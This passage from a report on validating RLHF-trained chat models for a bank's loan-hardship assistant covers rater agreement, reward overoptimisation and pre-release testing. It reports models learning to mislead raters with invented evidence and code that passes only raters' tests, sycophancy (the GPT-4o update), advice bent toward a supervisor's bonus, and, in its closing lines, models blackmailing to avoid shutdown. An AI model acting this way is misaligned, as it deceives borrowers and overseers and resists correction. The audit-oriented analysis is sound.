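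### When raters all agree

Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry fit can give the higher score to a reply that every rater considers worse, which violates a requirement voting theorists call Pareto optimality. Their result concerns a simple reward model that represents each reply as a list of numbers and scores it by taking a weighted sum. Each rater has a personal set of weights. The fit can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the reward model is able to express one.

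*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof works by adding two almost identical replies. The large disagreements about other replies determine the weights, and the small difference that everyone agrees on has too little influence to correct them. Two replies that differ only in the late fee they quote are almost identical as text, yet every competent rater would prefer the correct one. The proof shows that such a reversal can happen, but it does not show that it happens often.

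Using a larger reward model may not remove the failure. Ge and colleagues note that it disappears if the scores can take any values, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can still occur with much more flexible models. These include polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. They explain that disagreement discourages large scores, so replies share a limited amount of influence, and frequent comparisons or comparisons between very different replies get more of it. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the same is true of the deep networks that developers use.

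They also suggest that the problem matters more when developers judge replies by a few written principles. A large group of raters is seldom unanimous, whereas two principles often favor the same reply. For example, one reply to a borrower could be more accurate and more considerate than another and still score lower.

Some results are more encouraging. Hollender and Kraiczy show that weighted-sum rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly and all count equally, conditions that real data would only approximate. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single rater judges each comparison.

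### Do choices reveal which reply is better?

A rater who compares two replies to a borrower has to guess what will happen next. The rater may prefer "Don't worry, the bank will be understanding" without knowing that the bank will later charge a fee. *RLHS* (2025) argues that relying on this guess weakens RLHF, because a model can win approval by making the future look better than it will be. It proposes simulating the consequences before collecting the rater's judgement. In its experiments, models trained on these later judgements did better than models trained on immediate ones.

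A good fit to the ratings does not show that a reward model is sound. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a steady habit among raters, such as choosing the shorter answer or the more familiar format, fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If raters favored shorter answers, the reward model would give each reply a single consistent score and its predictions would match the raters' choices, but the score would partly measure length. To detect this, a validator needs facts from outside the comparisons, starting with who the raters were and what instructions they had.

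### Replies to the sceptics

The most natural reply is that models of loan default also rest on false assumptions. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe models as simplified representations whose assumptions make them useful but also limit them. No validator believes that a borrower's chance of default follows a logistic curve exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly defends the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated process, not a claim that human values are literally a single number.

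This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the objective merely because its assumptions are false. But a bank tolerates the curve in its default model partly because it can eventually check the estimates against actual defaults. Collecting more ratings of the same kind only lets it check whether the reward model predicts ratings. A bank can still make some use of a false assumption if it knows the direction of the error. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that when benefits have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the fit gives too little weight to very strong feelings. A bank that knew this could instruct its assistant to mention hardship plans, whatever the raters preferred.

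Developers can also choose richer models of preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader family, in which the difference between two replies is uncertain and need not follow a logistic curve. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and looks for a model that does at least as well as any permitted rival in direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion in their setting. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for weighted-sum rewards that satisfies both of their requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another.

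Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their alternative, which estimates a range of scores for each reply, on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, an ordinary reward model fitted to all the data preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The version of their model that scored replies by the low end of the range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% against 68%.

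Better methods exist, but a vendor may not have used one. If the vendor kept the Bradley–Terry model, the validator can now also ask how it compares with the alternatives. No method can extract information that the data lack. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that developers cannot identify hidden groups of raters from pairwise choices and would need rankings of at least three replies.

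The most useful counterargument for a validator is that developers state these assumptions precisely enough to test. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* provides a test for cycles. For each pair of neighboring replies in a loop, the validator converts the share of raters who prefer the first to the second into log odds, then adds up the results. If a single score fits the preferences, the total is zero. In the example of the three replies to a borrower, it is about 2.1. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a formal test of a related condition, which is that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most should not prefer C to A.

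Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies and how much from hidden context. In one version of their method, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined. The researchers could therefore detect that raters had followed different standards, even though the model had not been given that information.

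A test for cycles needs many ratings of the same replies. If a vendor collected only one rating for most pairs, its records could not show whether two thirds of raters preferred the warm reply or all of them did. A bank could have its own hardship staff rate the three replies a few hundred times, but that would test the bank's staff rather than the vendor's raters.

### How the objective fares in a soundness review

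The table applies SR 26-2's idea of a soundness review to the training objective. The verdicts are inferences.

| Part of the review | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training method follow from the objective? | Passes | The solution is exact, DPO follows from it, and the shift in scores does no harm |
| Does each reply have one score? | Undecided | A test for cycles on the vendor's data |
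| Do raters share a standard? | Passes for facts such as fees; fails for tone and priorities | Whether the question has a correct answer |
| Do choices reveal quality? | Undecided | Evidence from outside the comparisons |
| Is the penalty β well chosen? | Undecided | The vendor's tests of other values |
| Did the developer consider other methods? | Undecided | The vendor's reasons for its choice |

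Four of the six verdicts are undecided because the vendor holds the relevant evidence, if any exists. In those cases the sceptics have shown that the formulas alone cannot justify the design, but they have not ruled out that other evidence could.

Their argument about disagreement is stronger. A bank may want evidence that training steered the assistant towards what benefits borrowers on average. Comparisons alone cannot guarantee that it did, regardless of how many there were or which formula the vendor used. The vendor would also need to know how much each reply mattered to the people who preferred it.

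## Whether the preference data suits a bank's use

A validator cannot determine from the training formulas whether raters picked good replies, so the next step is to examine the ratings. A soundness review covers data selection. Extending this to preference data is an inference, but validators already ask where loan records came from, who compiled them and how reliable they are. Several developers have published their ratings or explained how they collected them, which gives some idea of what a validator would find.

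### Who the raters were and what they compared

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT. OpenAI chose people who did well on a screening test of sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers. A bank would also have wanted to know whether the contractors could tell a correct description of a repayment plan from a wrong one.

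The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and most came from people trying out OpenAI's models. About 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and 8% were chat. OpenAI sorted the prompts by type of task, not by subject, so the breakdown does not show how many concerned debt.

The raters' instructions also changed between training and testing. When aims conflicted, as when a user asked for something harmful, raters put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A validator would want to know this, because the evaluation applies a different standard from the one the model learned.

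Newer datasets use more raters and more specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. NVIDIA had no specialist group for finance. The prompts came from two public collections of conversations with chat models, and some probably concern money, but a question about a missed payment would most likely have gone to a generalist.

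Scale AI and Translated managed these raters. Scale AI's raters usually called one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often hedged. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, although Translated's raters may also have had easier prompts. If a vendor uses the strength of a preference in training, the validator should check whether that strength reflects the answers or the company that managed the raters.

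### What 73% agreement means

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To interpret this, suppose that each rater matches the majority view with chance *q*, independently of the others and equally often for every pair of answers. Two raters agree if both match the majority or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If *q* is 0.84, raters would agree in about 73% of comparisons (0.706 + 0.026), and each would depart from the majority view in about 16%.

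The same formula gives a value of *q* for other studies. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of answers. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, averaging over an hour per comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days, so the last row of the table shows how often people agreed with themselves.

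| Who compared | Agreement | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters | 72.6% | 84% |
| Other raters, who produced no training data for InstructGPT | 77.3% | 87% |
| Raters of 300 pairs of answers | Nearly 80% | Nearly 89% |
| Professionals judging work in their own occupation | 71% | 82% |
| The same people, three days later | 68% | 80% |

A majority of raters can be wrong, so the 16% figure for InstructGPT's labels should not be read as an error rate. If every rater preferred a soothing reply that left out the late fee, they would agree perfectly, but training on their labels would teach the assistant to mislead borrowers.

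The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that raters always agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Agreement would still be 73%, but more than half of the labels would be arbitrary. Or suppose that 84% of raters consistently valued frankness over warmth and the other 16% did the opposite. On pairs that forced this choice, two raters would again agree 73% of the time, even though nobody had made a mistake.

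These explanations call for different remedies. If raters make independent mistakes, taking the majority of three ratings would raise the chance of recovering the general view from 84% to about 93%. If they hold different values, a third rating only improves the estimate of how they are divided.

Asking people again helps to separate the two, because someone with settled values should usually repeat a choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called one answer much better preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time. For slight preferences the figure was 58.6%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. The experiment covered only 75 comparisons, all about how a model should use its memory of a user, so it is weak evidence about other subjects, but it does suggest that settled values are not the whole explanation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine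 Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings record stable preferences, others weak ones that depend on context, and others no preference at all, and that developers lack tools to tell them apart.

Expertise alone does not seem to produce agreement. The professionals in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues agreed slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors, though the professionals' tasks were much harder and they also considered style and format. Agreement probably depends more on the question raters answer. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, experts decided whether work passed specific checks, such as containing the right calculated value. They agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. A bank could expect similar agreement on whether a reply states the correct late fee, but not on which of two accurate replies is better.

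High agreement may also result from deleting disagreements. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Wang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, and report 0.89 for their dataset and 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports only 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another dataset.

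Filtering probably explains much of this gap. For each comparison, NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. The lower figure for HelpSteer2 covers about 12,000 pairs, and the higher one covers 9,125. Removing careless ratings is sensible, but the same rule would also remove a pair on which hardship staff and debt advisers disagreed. A validator should therefore ask for the agreement rate calculated before any ratings or pairs were removed.

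### What raters reward

A dataset can be reliable and still reward the wrong things. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out what raters favour without having to guess it beforehand. They turned each answer into an embedding, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and trained a small neural network to break that difference into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature, for example as "uses emojis". They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length, which earlier research had shown raters often reward.

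They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. On average, the features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power that a reward model had beyond chance. The table lists some of the results, and its last column is an inference about how they apply to the missed-payment assistant.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in chance of winning | Possible effect on the assistant |
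|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 points | Avoids admitting that it does not know whether a borrower qualifies for a plan |
| Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | HH-RLHF | +7 points | Answers before finding out which loan the borrower means |
| Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | Community Alignment | +12 points | Plays down the consequences of missing another payment |
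| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 points | Makes a reply look organised, whether or not it is right |
| Refuses a request | LMArena | −31 points | Gives in to a borrower who demands a waiver |

These are correlations, so they do not prove that raters chose an answer because of the feature. The requests refused in LMArena were mostly toxic, and a model trained on those ratings might still refuse to waive a fee. But a reward model can learn a correlation whatever caused it, so a validator has reason to test each of these behaviours.

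Raters' preferences also differed between datasets. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, while raters in Community Alignment marked such answers down. Developers often mix datasets, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Clear instructions and verified ratings improved the models. A vendor's assurance that it used several respected datasets would therefore be weak evidence that the data suits a bank's use.

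In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. They warn that a reward model might also penalise this emphasis on prompts where sustainability is relevant. The same could happen with hardship plans. If the plans appeared mostly in answers to people who were not in difficulty, raters would reasonably reject those answers, and the assistant might learn not to mention plans to people who needed them.

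There is less evidence here that raters reward agreement with the user. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) classified the reasons raters wrote after NVIDIA told them to focus on substance. Only 1.4% mentioned factors linked to sycophancy and 5.9% mentioned style, although earlier studies had found that both substantially influence judgements. This is encouraging, but few people would write that they chose an answer because it flattered them. Stated reasons are still somewhat informative. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of raters' explanations matched at least one feature that Movva and colleagues had found in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% when the features were chosen at random from those absent from the pair.

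Someone with access to the data can fix some of these problems. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which raters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original labels and 25% expected from guessing. The correction did not measurably lower scores on other tests. A bank that has only the finished model cannot correct the labels and would have to look for the fault in the assistant's replies.

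### Does general training change financial behaviour?

None of these datasets was designed to teach a model how to handle money, but general training can still affect how it does so. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained a small open model, Mistral, on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would stake on a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average fell from $6.98 before the training to $1.82 after it. The bet breaks even on average, so the smaller stakes were more cautious but no less correct.

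The researchers also had both versions read transcripts of large companies' earnings calls and forecast whether each company would raise or cut its investment, on a scale from −1 to 1. After training, the average forecast fell from 0.124 to 0.001. They interpret this as excessive caution, but they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as 0, so the trained model may have stopped giving useful answers. Training on only one of the three qualities made the forecasts better at explaining what companies later invested.

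*AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), a revised version of the study, tested 50 models and trained five of them. A 10% rise in a model's score on ethics questions reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. This caution could persist even when the prompt told a model to love risk. Offered a bet that was favourable on average, the original Mistral staked $8.16 of $10 under that instruction, while the version trained on all three qualities staked nothing. But the version trained only to be harmless staked $9.00, so the training did not always produce caution that persisted.

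For a validator, the main limitation is that the researchers trained the models to imitate good answers rather than on preference data. The training may also have changed more than the models' caution, since Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. The study therefore shows that a small amount of general-purpose training can change a model's financial choices, but not that preference training will change them in the same way.

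Later work is less consistent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested six models with a standard questionnaire on risk tolerance. All six scored "average", including two models tested both before and after training to follow instructions. The trained versions responded more strongly when told to be aggressive, the opposite of what persistent caution would produce. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used a different test and found that all twelve of its models avoided risk, to degrees that varied by developer. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) found Llama more conservative than Gemini, and GPT moderately aggressive.

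A bank cannot assume that a well-behaved model is cautious, or that two vendors' models would give the same borrower the same advice. Suppose a borrower can join a hardship plan today or wait two weeks for the first wages from a new job. The bank could ask each model it is considering which option the borrower should choose, and ask again after each update. The answers would show whether the vendor's training had affected a decision that matters to borrowers, though not which ratings caused a difference.

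### Could a bank collect its own ratings?

A bank that distrusts a vendor's raters could have its own staff compare replies and use their choices to train the assistant further. Research on risk suggests this could work. Wang, Li and Chen found that further training changed a model's attitude to risk more reliably than prompts did, and Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to closely match chosen levels of risk tolerance. But the target in both studies came from a formula, and hardship staff would not be as consistent as a formula.

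A bank could collect its own preference data without a prohibitive amount of staff time. If three employees each rated 2,000 pairs at five minutes a pair, the work would take 500 hours in total. They could first check the facts in each reply, where they should nearly always agree, and then judge its tone. The bank would then have raters it could question, instructions it had written, and prompts from its own borrowers.

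Staff may still favour the bank, so some raters should come from outside, such as debt advisers or people who have been in arrears. Further training also starts from a model the vendor has already shaped. If none of the bank's 2,000 pairs involves a borrower in prison, the vendor's unknown raters may determine how the assistant answers such a borrower.

### When disagreement is not error

Defenders of preference data can also reply that disagreement among raters is often legitimate. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording, differing interpretations or differing values, and warns that majority votes can under-represent some groups. In a harmless example, Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Those raters were not wrong, and a developer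 could give them paragraphs.

This is a good defence of the raters, so a validator should not reject a dataset merely because agreement is 73%. It is a weaker defence of the finished model, because a single assistant serves everyone and someone has to decide whose preference prevails. The theorems on combining preferences show that the standard formula does not make that decision neutrally. For the missed-payment assistant, the bank should treat disagreement about the amount of a fee as error and correct it. It should keep a record of disagreement about frankness and kindness and be able to explain which view it adopted.

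### A data file that a validator could review

A file for the missed-payment assistant would need more than a list of preferred and rejected replies. No agency has specified what the file should contain, so the following proposal is an inference from the soundness standard and the research on ratings.

| Part of the file | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Raters | How many there were, who employed them, their knowledge of lending, and whether any had been in arrears |
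| Instructions | The full text, every revision, and what to do when a kind reply is less accurate |
| Prompts | Their sources and dates, and the number about job loss, illness, bereavement and multiple loans |
| Replies | Which model wrote each one, and how the two replies in a pair differed |
| Ratings | Every rater's choice, its strength and the reason, with a code in place of the rater's name |
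| Repeat ratings | A sample that the same people judged again some days later |
| Facts | The correct fee, due date and plan rules for each case, from the bank's records |
| Deletions | Every rating or pair that someone removed, and why |
| Rewarded features | The effects of length, certainty, optimism and agreement with the borrower |

With the individual ratings, a validator could calculate agreement separately for facts and tone, and for hardship staff and debt advisers. A sample of 200 pairs, each rated by two people, would measure an agreement rate of 73% to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the near-unanimous agreement a bank should expect on fees.

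The validator should also check how the replies in each pair differed, because raters can express a preference only about something that varies. If both replies in every pair mentioned the hardship team, the validator could not tell whether raters valued the mention, however many ratings it had.

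## Whether tests before release catch models that learn to win approval

Good preference data does not guarantee a good model, so a bank will also want test results. SR 26-2 treats testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis, and a bank that applied its principles to a chat model might rely heavily on such tests. They suit a model that predicts defaults because its developers fit it to defaults, not to the validator's opinion. But developers of a preference-trained model fit it to people's opinions of its answers, and often test it by collecting more opinions. The missed-payment assistant could therefore score higher by giving borrowers better answers or by getting better at pleasing whoever scores it.

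### When the measured score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation means pushing a measured score so far that the quality it stood for falls. To observe it, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, and fitted smaller reward models to the rest, as a developer would with human choices. Then they trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model.

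Both scores rose at first. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Let d be the square root of the divergence between the trained model and the one it started from, so that d grows as training proceeds. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model scores zero. The number *a* reflects how much the training helps, and *b* reflects how much the flaws in the smaller reward model hurt. Gao and colleagues also generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which gave the curve d × (a − b × d). They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

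The formulas imply that the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak's d under reinforcement learning, and at twice the peak's d when picking the best answer. Beyond that point the trained model is worse than the one it started from, even if its measured score is still improving. A validator who sees only the measured score cannot tell whether the vendor stopped before or after the peak.

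Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than guessing. A bank whose hardship staff rated 2,000 pairs would probably have too few to train a reward model from a plain language model, though it might need fewer if it started from an existing reward model.

In this experiment, the penalty in the RLHF objective worked like stopping training earlier. At any given d, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, a validator learns more by asking when the vendor stopped training, and on what evidence, than by asking how large the penalty was.

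Another limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues note that their curves do not include the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form also fits DPO and similar methods. Its measure of true quality was how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds a theory that separates how far training moves a model from how much preference data supports the move, but it leaves accurate scaling laws to future work. A bank therefore cannot yet use the number of comparisons a vendor collected to calculate how far the vendor could safely train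 the model.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A vendor might show the bank that its reward model accurately predicts raters' choices in comparisons the vendor had held back. That accuracy is an average over the kinds of answers raters saw, but training changes the answers the language model writes. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may treat longer as always better, and training may then produce answers longer than any that raters judged. They think failures of this kind explain most of the fall in the gold score.

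A much rarer error could make the missed-payment assistant fail. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 contains an invented reference number for a waiver, and that the reward model scores such replies 1.5 points too high. A test on 1,000 held-out pairs covers 2,000 replies, so there is about an 82% chance that it includes no invented number and the reward model passes. But with β at 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an invented number by e^15, or about 3.3 million. If the replies otherwise deserved equal scores, more than 99% of the assistant's replies would contain an invented number.

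Real training may stop far short of that, and somebody would notice long before 99%. Still, an error too rare to show up in the reward model's test can become common in the finished assistant. A validator should therefore check how well the reward model agrees with people on the finished assistant's replies, as well as on the original comparisons.

### Raters who were more often wrong after training

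Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied errors that are hard for people to spot. They trained small open models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

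For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong answers that raters accepted before RLHF | After |
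|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes when judging the trained models' work, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. Laziness does not explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

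The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater had written but only 26.8% of the full test set.

The models were small by today's standards, and the raters had limited time. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a bank's assistant. But an employee with three minutes to approve a reply to a borrower is in much the same position as the raters, and may accept a wrong statement about a hardship plan because the assistant explains it well.

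Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the problem was mainly what the researchers rewarded, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a product already in wide use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. A week later, it published its fullest account of the problem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

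The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of users' feedback, stored memories and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

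Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might cause, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

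Experienced staff also spent time talking to each new model, a practice OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the users who tried the model had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

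By Sunday, April 27, early use had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards the company promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance, and its release notes had included too little information about the changes.

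### Which check would have stopped the launch?

OpenAI is not a bank and the guidance did not apply to it, so what follows is an inference about how the checks would have worked.

Outcomes analysis would probably not have helped, at least in the form OpenAI used. The A/B test compared two versions on real users, but it mostly measured whether they liked the answers, which the thumbs-up signal had already rewarded. To help, the test would have had to measure something else, such as whether people later regretted following the advice.

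A review of the developmental evidence might have done better. The 2011 guidance called for one after any material change, and a validator could have asked why a thumbs-up should count as a sign of a good answer. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But the fault seems to have come from several changes together, and nobody could have worked out from the documents how strongly their combination would affect the model.

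Effective challenge is the best candidate. The testers who had doubts knew the model well and had noticed a real problem, but they lacked the standing to stop the launch. If one of them could have insisted on a week's delay, OpenAI could have used the time to find out what felt wrong, perhaps by asking the model the same question in a neutral and a hopeful tone. Without such a follow-up, the delay would have achieved little. A validator who blocks launches on vague impressions without checking them will also soon lose the authority to do so.

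Monitoring did catch the problem quickly, three days after the release began, but people had already received the bad advice. A bank that relied on the model would have needed to rerun a sycophancy test regularly to notice the unannounced change.

### Sycophancy when money is involved

Borrowers' ratings might not reveal a sycophantic assistant. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) summarises a study in which people trusted sycophantic answers more than balanced ones and could not tell which answers were sycophantic and which were objective. They also said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot for advice. A bank that measured the missed-payment assistant by customer satisfaction could easily reward it for flattering borrowers.

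Newer models resist plain falsehoods much better than older ones. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a benchmark of 22 models in which the advanced ones followed a false claim, stated with authority, in at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model. Users with something to gain may still be more successful. The same paper describes one study in which a self-interested user persuaded a customer-service agent to grant an exception that its policy forbade, and another in which an agent that screened sales leads accepted a sales representative's claim in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it. A borrower who insists that "your colleague already waived the fee" would put the assistant in a similar position.

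In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI systems, measured sycophancy on financial questions with known answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly, whether or not the user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the researchers added invented details about the user's beliefs and preferences that pointed away from the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 71% when the user proposed a wrong answer, and to 24% with the invented details.

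GPT-5.2 did not mention the influence of those details in about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Using another model to remove biased information from the prompt brought its accuracy back only to 67%. This was a harsh test, because Zhao and colleagues wrote the details specifically to mislead, and both developers have since released newer models. The results still matter to a bank that stores notes about its borrowers. If a note records that the borrower "believes the bank has agreed to waive the fee" and the software passes it to the assistant, the assistant may answer as if the bank had agreed.

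Pressure can also come from the organisation that uses the model. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. A cut would raise current earnings and could secure the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. They told all the models to be objective, but told some that they reported to the chief executive and others that they reported to an external auditor. When the bonus was at risk, the models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, and those reporting to the auditor raised theirs by 4.3 points.

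The difference of 3.8 points is weak evidence, since even a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.065. In a more convincing follow-up experiment, So and Imas kept the chief executive as supervisor but changed who would receive the bonus. The models raised their cuts by 12.2 points when the supervisor stood to gain and by 4.2 points when another executive did. Only five of the original eight models clearly responded to the chief executive's bonus, and some of the eight were already old.

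By analogy, a bank might tell its assistant that it works for the collections department. To test whether this matters, the bank could run the same borrowers' messages with and without that statement and count how often the assistant mentions hardship plans.

Agreeing with a customer is sometimes right. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), changing only a household's answer to a question about risk moved the recommended share of stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice moved it by no more than 4.2 points. A cautious client should probably own fewer stocks, so some movement is right. *One Size Fits None* (2026) argues that models respond almost entirely to how much risk clients want and take too little account of how much they can afford, given their income, savings and plans. Similarly, a borrower who offers to pay double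 next month is certainly willing to pay but may not be able to. A good assistant would ask whether the borrower has found a job, even though replying "Great, thank you!" might get a higher rating.

These financial experiments show that models can be sycophantic about money, but not why, because none of them compared a model before and after preference training. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* attributes sycophancy to preference data that rewards agreement, but that explanation comes from research on assistants in general.

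### Training to the test

When tests miss a fault, the developer can add a test for it, as OpenAI did for sycophancy, but the new test loses much of its value if the developer then trains the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined this problem using older versions of the company's Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, these models had sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

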